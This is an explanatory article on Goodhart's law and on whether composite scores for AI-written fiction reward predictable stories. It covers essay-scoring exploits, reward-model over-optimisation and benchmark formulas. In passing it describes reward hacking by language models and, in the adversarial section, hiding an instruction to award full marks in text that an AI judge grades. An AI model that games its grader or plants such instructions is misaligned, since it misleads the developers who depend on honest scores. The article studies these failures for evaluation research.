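# Goodhart's Law and Creative Writing Scores: Do Composite Metrics Reward Predictable Fiction?

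## What does Goodhart's law say, and what is a composite score of fiction?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people try to raise it. It began as a remark about monetary policy, and researchers in education, public administration and artificial intelligence (AI) have since applied it to their own fields. It matters for AI because developers grade and train language models with numbers that stand in for things they cannot measure directly, such as how good a story is. For generated fiction, the number is often a composite score, which combines marks on several criteria, some for craft and some for meeting the requirements of a brief. The evaluator cares about the story's quality, called the target, and uses the score as a measurable stand-in, or proxy, for it. Goodhart's law predicts that raising the proxy far enough will stop improving the target,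 but it doesn't predict how the stories will change instead. One suspicion is that they drift toward default content, meaning the names, settings, plot turns and phrases that a model produces first when nothing steers it away from them.

### A brief and its score

Suppose a brief asks for a story of at most 600 words, set in a harbour town in winter, in which a brass key changes hands. That makes four constraints, requirements that a reader or a program can check: the length, the town, the season and the key. The rubric, the written list of criteria for marking, adds marks out of ten for prose, character and plot. The composite score is the plain average of two numbers, the mean craft mark and the share of constraints met, both out of ten. (Evaluators have other ways of combining marks, with consequences of their own.)

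In one response, a woman inherits her grandmother's house, a neighbour hands her the key, it opens a box of letters, and she forgives her mother. The grader gives the story 7 for prose, 6 for character and 8 for plot, a mean of 7. It meets all four constraints, which scores 10, and averaging 7 and 10 gives a composite of 8.5. In another response, two brothers stake the key at cards every night of a frozen January, neither knowing what it opens, and the story stops in the middle of a hand. It gets 9, 8 and 7, a mean of 8. At 640 words, it is forty over the limit, so it meets only three of the four constraints, which scores 7.5 and brings the composite to 7.75. An editor might well prefer the second story, even though its composite is lower.

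These marks are invented, and other invented marks could just as easily have put the stranger story ahead. Determining whether real scores favor one kind of story requires evidence.

### The law in three wordings

Charles Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England in the early 1970s, when the Bank relied on a statistical relationship between the money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank preferred to use a broad measure of money, £M3, as its guide. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for £M3 but remained stable for a narrower measure, M1. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls a similar pattern in most developed countries, where the measure that failed worst was almost always the one the central bank had chosen. He made the point in what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, writing that an observed statistical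 regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ..." (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976, says the first reference to the law was in Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management*.

The American social scientist Donald Campbell independently reached a similar idea, and Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, puts Campbell first. Campbell presented a version of the paper in Hungary in May 1974 and published it as *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). According to the reprint, Campbell (2011), the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it will be "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to ...". Campbell's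 law therefore covers damage to the activity as well as to the number. In Texarkana, for example, contractors whose pay depended on gains in pupils' test scores taught the answers to items on the final test. Campbell thought tests could be valuable indicators under ordinary teaching but lost this value when the scores became the goal. Similarly, a fiction score may agree well with editors about stories that nobody wrote to raise it, but that is weak evidence that it will agree with them about stories written for that purpose.

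The most quoted wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in a glossary for open research, Strathern was writing about examination performance. Her "target" is the proxy, the number people try to raise. Her claim is stronger than Goodhart's, which was only that a statistical regularity tends to collapse under pressure. A score may remain a good measure if someone uses it only to discard the worst tenth of a pile of stories.

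### Four ways for a score and quality to come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and they distinguish four kinds.

Regressional Goodhart needs nothing more than an imprecise measure. If the score is quality plus random noise, anyone who selects for a high score selects for high noise as well. Take a judge whose score equals the quality of the story plus an error. Quality and error are independent, both follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, and both have the same variance. One story scores 2 points above average. Since the two ingredients are statistically alike, each accounts on average for half of the excess, so the best estimate is that the story is 1 point above average in quality and had 1 point of luck. The general rule is:

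expected quality above average = score above average × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

With an error variance three times that of quality, the same story would be only half a point better than average.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about AI agents, describes this as seemingly the easiest form to beat, because one can apply Bayes' rule and discount the score. Discounting corrects the estimate but doesn't change the choice. If every score is halved, the same story still ranks first. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a commentary on the classification, favours excluding plain error from the law, because "Goodhart" suggests something going unexpectedly wrong. The more important limit for fiction is that pure noise makes the winning story worse than its score, but no more conventional than the losers. Error favours default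 content only if part of the error rewards that content. Suppose the score is the sum of quality, a bonus for familiar material, and noise, all independent and normal with equal variance. A story 3 points above average is then expected to be 1 point above average in each, so someone who picks it for its quality also unintentionally picks more familiar material.

In the halving example, a higher score means a better story on average, however high the score goes. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether this holds depends on the tails of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. The paper calls the law weak when further optimisation is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful, and long tails make the strong form more likely. A judge who occasionally gives enormous marks for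 something irrelevant is therefore more dangerous than one who is slightly wrong about everything.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation goes beyond the range in which the proxy and the goal went together. Among ordinary student stories, those with more sensory detail might also be better, so a rubric that counts such detail would work. But optimising hard for that count would produce stories that add sensory detail to every object, even where it serves no purpose. *Embedded Agency* attributes the danger to optimising too hard, which leads to atypical cases. That fits awkwardly with a drift toward predictable fiction, unless a model's stories can be unlike human writing and still be much like each other.

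In causal Goodhart, someone raises a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of length. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so an automatic scorer may come to reward length. Selecting answers by that score then yields longer answers that are no better. The equivalent in fiction is a thin story padded to the length of a richly imagined one.

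Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own aims, like Campbell's contractors in Texarkana. One example is a contestant who notices that a judge gives higher marks to stories about dead parents, and so writes a parent's death into the opening line. Another is someone who hides an instruction to award full marks in a text that a language model will grade. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not study this kind in 2022, because the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate their scorer, but it warned that later models might be able to.

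A composite score requires a writer to satisfy many criteria at once, which may offer some protection against Goodhart's law. Campbell assumed, like many commentators, that using several imperfect indicators together would ease the problem, though he noted that one earlier author doubted it. Manheim and Garrabrant expect multiple metrics to behave much like a single one. The arithmetic gives some support to both views. Averaging four marks with independent errors cuts the error variance to a quarter, but it doesn't reduce the effect of a taste that influences all four. Such shared tastes are likely when one judge fills in the whole rubric in a single reading.

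### From grading stories to training on the grades

Two kinds of automatic grader are common. An AI judge is a language model prompted to mark a text or choose the better of two, usually with a rubric. A reward model gives each story a number, and developers train it on people's choices between pairs of stories written to the same prompt. In the usual version, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the gap between two stories' numbers determines the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring one: about 73 per cent for a gap of 1 and about 88 per cent for a gap of 2. If the numbers are equal, the chance is 50 per cent for each story. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rubric covers only what its writers thought to include, whereas a reward model can encode preferences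 that are hard to put into words. Those may include typicality bias, a rater's tendency to prefer familiar text over equally good unfamiliar text.

The simplest way to use a grader is best-of-n, which generates n drafts, scores them all and keeps the top one, without changing the model. Under the assumptions of the halving example, with quality and error each having a standard deviation of 1 point, the best-scoring of 10 drafts will on average score about 2.2 points above the mean, while its true quality will be about 1.1 points above the mean. With 100 drafts, those figures rise to about 3.5 and 1.8. Generating more drafts therefore produces a better story on average, but also increases the amount by which the score overstates its quality.

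Reinforcement learning changes the model. In the variant that Baldo and colleagues describe, the model writes a group of responses to one prompt, a grader scores each, and the training program subtracts the group's average from each score. Four stories with scores of 6, 7, 7 and 8 become −1, 0, 0 and +1. The program then adjusts the model to make the +1 story more probable and the −1 story less probable, and moves to the next prompt. Because the grader scores each story separately, the result doesn't depend on whether a high-scoring story has the same ending as earlier ones.

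Developers often subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. This is called the KL penalty, after Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. The penalty makes the model less likely to produce strange text that happens to score well, but it also preserves the starting model's defaults among texts that score the same. In the exact solution to the penalised problem, the new probability of each text is proportional to its old probability times a factor that depends only on its score. If two stories score the same and the starting model was ten times likelier to write one of them, that story remains ten times likelier.

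Over-optimisation means pushing a proxy past the point where the target stops improving. Researchers have located this point on measured curves. Reward hacking means raising the proxy in ways that do not improve the target, or that harm it. Detecting either requires another estimate of quality. Baldo and colleagues use an outside benchmark, and treat it as a sign of hacking when the benchmark score falls while the reward rises. But the benchmark is also a proxy, so this method would miss a fault common to both scores.

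### Three meanings of "predictable", and two claims

Complaints about predictable fiction can concern its wording. Perplexity measures how improbable that wording is under a given language model, so more predictable wording has lower perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely next words.

A story can also be predictable because its content is familiar to readers, who may have read other stories about the locked box of letters. This kind of predictability depends on the reader. It doesn't always coincide with probable wording, because a writer can tell a worn-out story in ornate, improbable sentences or a new one in plain sentences.

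The remaining sense is repetition across many outputs, which can't be seen in any single text. Baldo and colleagues give the example of a model that begins most of its replies with "Okay", which is a problem even though each reply is harmless on its own. Similarly, an odd invented surname may seem fresh to someone reading one story even if the model uses it in half the stories it writes.

Discussions often confuse these senses. *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, an essay on the website of the writer Gwern Branwen, argues that existing benchmarks score outputs in isolation and so fail to penalise mode collapse, the narrowing of a model's outputs to a few recurring kinds. This complaint about repetition is sound for any score computed one story at a time. The essay also asserts that ordinary people rating poetry prefer the output of tuned models "because of the mode-collapse".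 But a person reading one poem cannot see mode collapse. They may instead like a familiar style, which takes different evidence to establish.

The suspicion about composite scores likewise contains two claims. The ranking claim is that, of two equally good finished stories, the more default one scores higher. The optimisation claim is that training a model to raise the score, or keeping only the highest-scoring drafts, moves the output toward default content.

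The ranking claim and the optimisation claim can each be true without the other. Suppose a judge gives high scores to surprise endings and low scores to conventional stories. The ranking claim is false for this judge, but a model trained on its scores might learn one surprise ending and attach it to every story, making that ending the new default. Conversely, a score might be higher for default stories, yet training on it might change little because the starting model already writes almost nothing else. To test the ranking claim, researchers need stories that are independently matched for quality but differ in how default they are. To test the optimisation claim, they need to compare a model's output before and after optimisation, across enough prompts to reveal repetition.

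## What happened when earlier measures of writing became targets?

Exam candidates, teachers and programmers were raising writing scores decades before developers trained models on marks for stories. Their texts are early evidence on the optimisation claim because readers could see how the writing changed as the scores rose. Some of it became bland and uniform, and some became showy or stopped making sense.

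### Essays written for a machine

Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, traces automated essay scoring to Ellis Page. In 1966 Page distinguished qualities a reader cares about, such as apt word choice, from features a computer can count, such as the share of words missing from a list of common ones. Fifty years later e-rater, a program owned by Educational Testing Service (ETS), still worked in much the same way. ETS runs the GRE, an American admission test for graduate study. E-rater measured about ten features of an essay, multiplied each by a weight and added up the results. ETS chose the weights so that the totals matched human readers' marks as closely as possible. The features included errors in grammar and spelling, the variety of sentences, and the rarity and length of the words. E-rater used the number and length of paragraphs as proxies for organisation and development.

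In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates wanted to show that an essay could have the right features, mean nothing and still score well. In four weeks they wrote the BABEL generator, a program that takes up to three keywords and produces fluent-looking paragraphs full of long, rare words. "Student is both inquisitive and tranquil" is a typical clause. Perelman submitted 38 of these essays to ETS's practice site for the GRE, and 16 received a 6, the highest mark. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the limit of 1,000. Perelman reached that length by shuffling together the paragraphs of two essays generated from the same keywords.

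ETS's own researchers confirmed the fault on a much larger scale in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018). They generated 106,239 BABEL essays, and the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them 4 or 5 out of 6. A 2016 version, which added measures of coherence and grammaticality, lowered many of the marks to 3 on three of the five exam tasks but hardly changed those on the other two. They thought one possible explanation was that e-rater added up feature values without regard to how those values are usually distributed. The BABEL essays did not overlap with the genuine ones in sophistication of vocabulary. The formula was therefore marking essays far outside the ordinary range, which is extremal Goodhart in a very simple model.

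The odd vocabulary also made BABEL essays easy to detect. Cahill and colleagues trained a detector that made no errors in separating them from genuine essays in a test set of more than 41,000. It flagged fewer than a hundred of 434,656 essays from real examinations, and human readers had already given nearly all of those the lowest mark or declined to score them.

Perelman replied that this solved a problem that did not exist, because no candidate could run BABEL in an exam room. Candidates could, however, memorise long words and pad their paragraphs. Cahill and colleagues agreed that no student was likely to write anything like a BABEL essay. They also cited an earlier experiment in which replacing up to 5 per cent of an essay's words with longer, rarer synonyms left 80 to 90 per cent of scores unchanged. For the GRE, a human reader marks every essay alongside e-rater, and a second reader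 marks it when the two scores disagree. BABEL showed that nonsense could score well, but it provides little evidence of what candidates actually wrote.

ETS researchers found that e-rater scored real candidates' GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher, on average, than human readers did. One explanation they considered, quoted by Perelman, is that coaching schools had candidates memorise large chunks of text. If this is right, e-rater favoured memorised passages because they were grammatical and well structured, while human readers may have noticed that they were somewhat off the topic.

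Essay scoring has since moved to neural networks and language models. The Hechinger Report describes one such type as much more accurate than the older formulas but unable to show why an essay got its mark. According to *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026), automated scorers have agreed strongly with human raters at each stage of development, yet many have remained open to manipulation. They can also still miss criteria that nobody built into the score. In *Can Large Language Models Differentiate Harmful from Argumentative Essays?* (2026), three trained scoring models gave essays with harmful content clearly higher marks than ordinary argumentative ones. AI-generated essays read more smoothly than BABEL's, but ETS itself now warns that they can score highly on language features without strong reasoning or original thought.

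### Writing taught to the mark scheme

Checklists used by people have had similar effects. In the United States, complaints have centred on the five-paragraph essay, which has an introduction, three paragraphs of evidence and a conclusion. Hillocks, in *Research in Writing, Secondary School, 1984-2003*, argues that state tests trivialise writing by setting severe time limits and reducing it to a few such forms. Education Week's *Reading & Literacy* (2001) quotes Hillocks calling the five-paragraph essay "organized ignorance". But Hillocks thought Kentucky's test, which assessed portfolios of work in several genres, was the most likely to encourage good teaching.

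DeMartino describes an urban high school where the rubrics called for the formula every year. By their final year, the students were proficient at it and convinced that it would bring them success in college. Perelman cites an older case from Brooklyn College, where readers of placement essays found a whole batch that used the same connecting words ("however", "accordingly", "therefore") in the same order, paragraph by paragraph. These accounts are observational, so they can't separate the effect of a rubric from that of the teaching or the time limit, but they all describe writing that became more alike.

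In England, the pressure to meet targets led pupils to write ornate prose. *Teaching bad writing* (Barrs, 2019) starts its account with a 1999 report for the government's curriculum authority, which compared exam papers at different grades. The best papers used more abstract nouns and subordinate clauses, among other features, and the report recommended teaching those features directly, which risked causal Goodhart. Commercial marking schemes later encouraged adjectives, varied connectives and unusual vocabulary, known in classrooms as "wow words". One six-year-old, who knew his level and was trying to reach the next, began a piece about a wildlife park: "I raced buoyantly out of my house back into the caged domain."

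Stories suffered too. In an official example of marked work, an eleven-year-old's science fiction story opens with "a young but poor boy" repairing his droid. The assessor praises the sentence for its fronted adverbial, expanded noun phrase and two relative clauses. Barrs had once used modal verbs such as "might" and "could" as a research measure, because they tend to appear as children's thinking becomes more speculative. Barrs writes that teaching children to insert them would have "destroyed the measure".

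Barrs picks examples to suit an argument, and one of the official examples counts against that argument. The pupil whom the assessors placed above the expected standard wrote a tense scene about a dancer in short, plain sentences, and they praised her for it. Still, a parliamentary committee concluded in 2017 that the evidence did not support the idea that focusing on specific grammatical techniques improves writing overall. In November 2025 an independent curriculum review recommended revising the writing assessments for eleven-year-olds to support fluent writing, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Primary Education* (2025). In *Final report of the independent Curriculum and Assessment Review*, the NEU, a teachers' union, welcomed the review's acknowledgement that rote learning of grammatical terms is counterproductive.

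### Training a model on word overlap, then on preferences

The effect of a target is easier to isolate with language models, because researchers can train the same model with and without the target. An early target was ROUGE, which scores a summary by its overlap with a human-written one. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between.

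In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained three versions of a model to summarise news articles. One learned to predict each next word of human-written summaries, another learned by reinforcement to raise its ROUGE-L score, and the third did both. For 100 articles, five crowdworkers rated each version's summary from 1 to 10 without knowing which version had written it.

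| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The version with the highest ROUGE scores was the least readable by a wide margin. Its summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button starts with two good sentences and ends in scraps such as "The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, against 41.58 for the word-prediction version. ROUGE counts shared words whether or not they form sentences, so fragments could raise the model's score. The resulting text is closer to BABEL's nonsense than to bland prose. Adding word prediction back into the training fixed most of the problem. Since word prediction pulls a model toward probable wording, some pressure toward predictability improved the text in this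 case.

A learned reward did much better than ROUGE. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected about 65,000 human choices between pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a reward model on these choices, then used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty to train models to score higher on it. People preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to the posters' own summaries 61 per cent of the time. They preferred those from a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, 43 per cent of the time. Some of the gain came from the trained models writing longer summaries. After a correction for length, people still preferred the summaries from a larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, about 65 per cent of the time.

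As the researchers kept optimising against the same reward model, people's preference for the summaries rose at first and then fell, even though the reward model predicted further gains.

### The over-optimisation curves

Tracing that rise and fall in detail would take a great many human judgments, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The researchers treated its score, which they called the gold reward, as the truth. They used this model to label the better answer in pairs of answers to general instructions, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold reward changed.

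They measured the amount of optimisation by a distance, d, which is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting model. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on the number of drafts and equals log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. That makes d equal to 0 for a single draft, about 1.2 for ten drafts, 1.9 for a hundred and 2.4 for a thousand. If the average gold reward of the starting model is set at zero, these formulas fit the results:

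best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. A larger α makes the gold reward climb faster, and a larger β makes it decline earlier and more steeply. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak comes at d = 2, or about 150 drafts, where the gold reward is 1. The best of 10 drafts would score about 0.83, slightly more than the best of 22,000, which would score 0.75. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

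Under reinforcement learning, the peak is at log d = α/β − 1. Reinforcement learning moves the model much further for the same gain, so the same d does not represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods. The two curves look more alike when plotted against the proxy's score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

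The gold reward rises at first because the proxy can partly tell which answers are better. Some of the apparent gain is luck from the start, and the researchers attribute part of α to this regressional effect. As in the halving example, where errors are normally distributed, luck can slow the rise but can't reverse it. The researchers attribute the later fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. As optimisation continues, the answers become less like the proxy's training data, and it scores them less accurately. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data generally helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early. In the same kind of artificial setup, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) later reduced the problem by combining several reward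 models.

The curves measure how good the answers are, not how conventional. One published example gives a hint about conventionality. When the model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, its best answer out of 10 by proxy score was the familiar one, a sponge. The best out of 100 was a muddled sentence about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold reward from 0.48 to −0.34. The best out of 30,000 was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge. Optimisation led away from the default answer here, but this is a single riddle with a small proxy, and individual questions didn't follow the average curve closely.

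If the gold model has learned a typicality bias from human raters, however, a drift toward familiar text would register as improvement.

### The likelihood trap

The most direct way to make text predictable is to generate the text to which a language model assigns the highest probability. Developers of translation systems have long done something close to this with beam search, which keeps several promising partial sentences and extends the most probable ones. In open-ended writing, however, Holtzman and colleagues observed that the most probable texts become extremely repetitive.

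*Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) measured how human ratings of text change with the probability a language model assigns to it. 146 crowdworkers rated 100 passages, which covered a wide range of probabilities, on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Ratings rose with probability until the log probability reached −58.09, and then fell. The researchers call this the likelihood trap. For a passage of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), the length used in their main experiments, the turning point corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.

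In one of their examples, the opening was about the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team. A sensible continuation about the team's players had a log probability of −74, while a more probable one, at −14, added a few new words and then repeated the opening. A much less probable continuation of a different opening, at −229, was a string of broken words and names. The repetition is this section's clearest example of a drift toward predictable text, and the raters disliked it.

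Over most of the range, though, people gave higher ratings to more probable text, and fewer than 0.5 per cent of the model's ordinary samples were past the point where ratings began to drop. Ratings must have risen partly because more probable text contained less gibberish, which the model, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, readily produced. Ratings might rise less steeply or peak earlier with a newer model that rarely writes gibberish. The passages were also too short to reveal a familiar plot, so the experiment tested responses to predictable wording rather than predictable stories.

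Zhang and colleagues then tried to use the range in which human ratings rose with probability. They discarded every passage more probable than the turning point and favoured the most probable of the rest. Even within this range, selecting whole passages for their probability did poorly against methods that choose one token at a time, in a larger comparison with over 38,000 ratings of almost 10,000 samples. When quality mattered most, the best of those methods was nucleus sampling, which draws each token at random from the most likely candidates and excludes the rest.

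## Which stories does the arithmetic of a composite score favour?

In E-rater's weighted sum, an essay's length could make up for its lack of meaning. Anyone who designs a composite score for fiction must also decide how much a strength on one criterion can offset a weakness on another. That decision can determine which of two stories ranks higher, even when nobody disputes their marks on each criterion.

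### Ten elements and eighteen questions

Lech Mazur publishes benchmarks, standard tests for comparing language models, and one of them asks models for short stories written to demanding briefs. Each brief lists ten required elements: a character, an object, a concept, an attribute, an action, a method, a setting, a timeframe, a motivation and a tone. In version 4 the story must be 600 to 800 words long, and seven AI judges each mark it out of 10 on 18 questions. Eight questions concern craft and together carry 60 per cent of the weight. The other ten ask how well the story uses each element, and carry 40 per cent. A single craft question is therefore worth 7.5 per cent of the score, and a single element question 4 per cent. The story's final score is the mean of the judges' scores, according to Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity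 in LLMs?*

Version 1 gave the elements more weight. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* describes a rubric of 16 questions, six on craft and ten on the elements, with the mean mark as the score. If every question counted equally, the elements made up 62.5 per cent of the score.

Version 4, the last before Mazur switched to pairwise comparison, replaced the plain mean with a power mean. In general, a power mean raises each mark to some power p, averages the results using the weights, and then undoes the power. Mazur set p at 0.5, which means taking square roots, averaging them and squaring the answer:

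score = (weight₁ × √mark₁ + weight₂ × √mark₂ + …)²

Square roots grow more slowly as marks rise. Going from 4 to 5 adds 0.24 to the square root, while going from 9 to 10 adds only 0.16, so a one-point gain raises the score more when the original mark is low. Mazur calls the power mean a soft minimum. A true minimum would give a story its lowest mark and ignore the rest, whereas the power mean only moves the score somewhat below the average. Mazur wanted to reward stories that are good throughout, and to stop a brilliant feature from hiding a poor one.

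### Two stories with invented marks

Suppose two stories answer the same brief and receive these hypothetical marks. Story A includes every required element plainly and competently, and gets 8 on all 18 questions. Story B is much better written and gets 9.5 on every craft question. It handles five of the required elements plainly, for 8 each, but only hints at the other five, and the judges give those 4 each. For example, the required brass key never appears, and readers have to infer it from a door that stays shut.

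Story A scores 8 under any of these formulas. For story B, the calculations are:

plain weighted average: 0.6 × 9.5 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.10

power mean: (0.6 × √9.5 + 0.2 × √8 + 0.2 × √4)² = 7.92

Story B ranks first by the plain average, and story A ranks first by the power mean. B's power mean is 0.18 lower than its plain average, which equals the variance of the square roots of its marks. Story A gets the same score from both because its marks don't vary. With p at 0.5, the power mean is the plain average minus a penalty for uneven marks.

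| How the marks are combined | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted average (p = 1) | 8.00 | 8.10 |
| Version 4's power mean (p = 0.5) | 8.00 | 7.92 |
| Geometric mean (p approaching 0) | 8.00 | 7.72 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 8.00 | 7.24 |
| Lowest mark only | 8.00 | 4.00 |
| Equal weights on version 1's 16 questions | 8.00 | 7.31 |

Mazur's minimum is very soft, since B's score is close to its average and far from its lowest mark. The two formulas also pick different winners only within a narrow range of marks. If the judges gave the five oblique elements 4.3 each, B would win under both formulas, and at 3.4 it would lose under both. The weights can matter more than the square roots. With equal weights on version 1's questions, B loses by a wide margin even without square roots.

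A writer could raise B's score most by mentioning the key. If rewriting the five oblique elements plainly raised their marks to 8 and left the craft marks unchanged, the power mean would rise to 8.88. The score would still rise if the rewrite damaged the prose enough to lower every craft mark from 9.5 to 7.9. Under the plain weighted average, it would still rise with craft marks as low as 8.2. Most of the incentive therefore comes from the elements' 40 per cent weight, and the square roots add a little more.

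### EQ-Bench and WritingBench

EQ-Bench Creative Writing gives a brief's requirements much less weight. According to Schapiro and colleagues, an AI judge, Claude Sonnet, compares models' responses to 32 prompts head to head on nine criteria. The benchmark converts the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. The gap between two ratings gives the predicted chance that one side wins.

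*Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?*, a Japanese guide to the benchmark's third version, explains how models are rated. Each model answers every prompt three times, and the judge scores each of the 96 responses separately against a rubric. These scores give the model only a provisional rating. The judge then compares the model with its neighbours in the ranking, picks a winner on each criterion and shows the margin with one to five plus signs. Wider margins change the ratings more.

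Following the prompt is only one of the nine criteria. Two others, originality and the avoidance of clichés, directly penalise default content, and two more penalise showy vocabulary and gratuitous metaphor. If all nine counted equally, story B would probably beat story A easily, losing on following the prompt but winning on most of the rest. That result depends on whether the judge can recognise a cliché. The guide lists a possible bias towards phrases typical of language models among those the benchmark does not control for. EQ-Bench counts such phrases but publishes the count in a separate column.

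A related benchmark for longer stories, EQ-Bench Longform, shows how a weight meant to discourage one fault can reward dull writing. Its standard formula combines 12 marks out of 20, some for merits and some for flaws, after turning the flaw marks upside down. Forced poetry or metaphor counts five times as much as anything else, and the formula also raises that mark to the power 1.7. *POLARIS* (2026), a paper on training a small model to write long stories, compares how three versions of the model fared:

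| Mark or score | Fine-tuned on examples | Original model | After POLARIS training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent (out of 20) | 2.7 | 7.7 | 11.9 |
| Unsurprising (out of 20, a flaw) | 16.4 | 8.9 | 4.5 |
| Forced poetry (out of 20, a flaw) | 1.4 | 17.4 | 16.3 |
| Standard formula (out of 100) | 41.9 | 32.2 | 45.7 |
| Equal weights (out of 100) | 26.0 | 42.6 | 59.8 |

The fine-tuned version wrote incoherent, unsurprising stories, yet it scored well above the original model under the standard formula. Its prose was too plain to contain forced metaphors. Applied to these average marks, the formula gives it about 88 of a possible 320 points for avoiding them, while the original gets about 3. With equal weights, the original model scores higher.

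This is the clearest real case of a formula favouring dull text, but the text was also broken, so it is weak evidence about competent conventional fiction. The heavy weight also addresses a real fault. Two human annotators who read stories from the POLARIS-trained model complained of overloaded language, and one found parts of a story too "try hard". Across 18 models, equal weights correlated better with the paper's own quality rubric (0.93 against 0.72), though that rubric is also scored by an AI and is not an independent measure of quality.

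*WritingBench*, by Wu, Mei and colleagues, uses criteria tailored to each of its 1,000 writing tasks, 183 of which are in literature and the arts. Claude 3.7 wrote five criteria for each task, and human annotators reviewed them. A judge marks each criterion separately out of 10, and the score is the unweighted average. Scores based on these criteria matched human judgments 84 per cent of the time, compared with 67 and 58 per cent for two sets of fixed criteria. Those figures cover all kinds of writing, including financial reports and legal documents.

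Under this design, the importance of a constraint varies from brief to brief. If one of the five criteria covers the brass key, the key accounts for 20 per cent of the score, five times the weight of one element in Mazur's version 4. If none does, leaving the key out might not lower the score. Originality counts only when the model that writes the criteria includes it.

### Why craft and element marks rise together

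In version 4 of Mazur's benchmark, craft marks and element marks have a correlation of 0.836, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Whether a story uses a brass key is easier to judge than whether its characters are convincing, so this agreement might suggest that the judges assess craft sensibly too. Good writers may also be good at both, since a writer with enough control to make a character convincing can probably find a natural use for a key.

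The alternative is a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression affects marks that should be separate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) traces the study of halo effects in human ratings to Thorndike in 1920. A judge who likes story B's prose might decide that the missing key is implied, while a judge annoyed by its absence might find the characters less developed.

The correlation looks less striking once one allows for averaging. Suppose the 0.836 compares each story's mean craft mark with its mean element mark, and any two of the 18 questions are equally correlated. The correlation between the means is then

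80r ÷ √((8 + 56r) × (10 + 90r))

where r is the correlation between two single questions. An r of only about 0.36 gives 0.836, because averaging eight or ten marks smooths out the noise in each.

Marks for student essays often correlate more strongly than that. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models mark 2,377 essays in Portuguese and English. On the Portuguese essays, the average correlation between two criteria ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, depending on the judge. For trained human raters of some of the English essays, it ranged from 0.54 to 0.74. Sunkavalli warns that these correlations mostly reflect real differences in ability and are not in themselves evidence of halo. To estimate halo, Sunkavalli measured the correlation that remained after a statistical model accounted for essay quality, judge strictness and criterion difficulty, which averaged 0.26 across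 the judges.

Part of that remainder came from marking all the criteria in one request. When six of the cheaper models marked each criterion in a separate request, the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. A first comparison with human raters suggested that the AI judges showed more halo, but a check on the same essays and criteria found the opposite, and Sunkavalli regards the question as open. These results come from student essays, and judges may behave differently on fiction.

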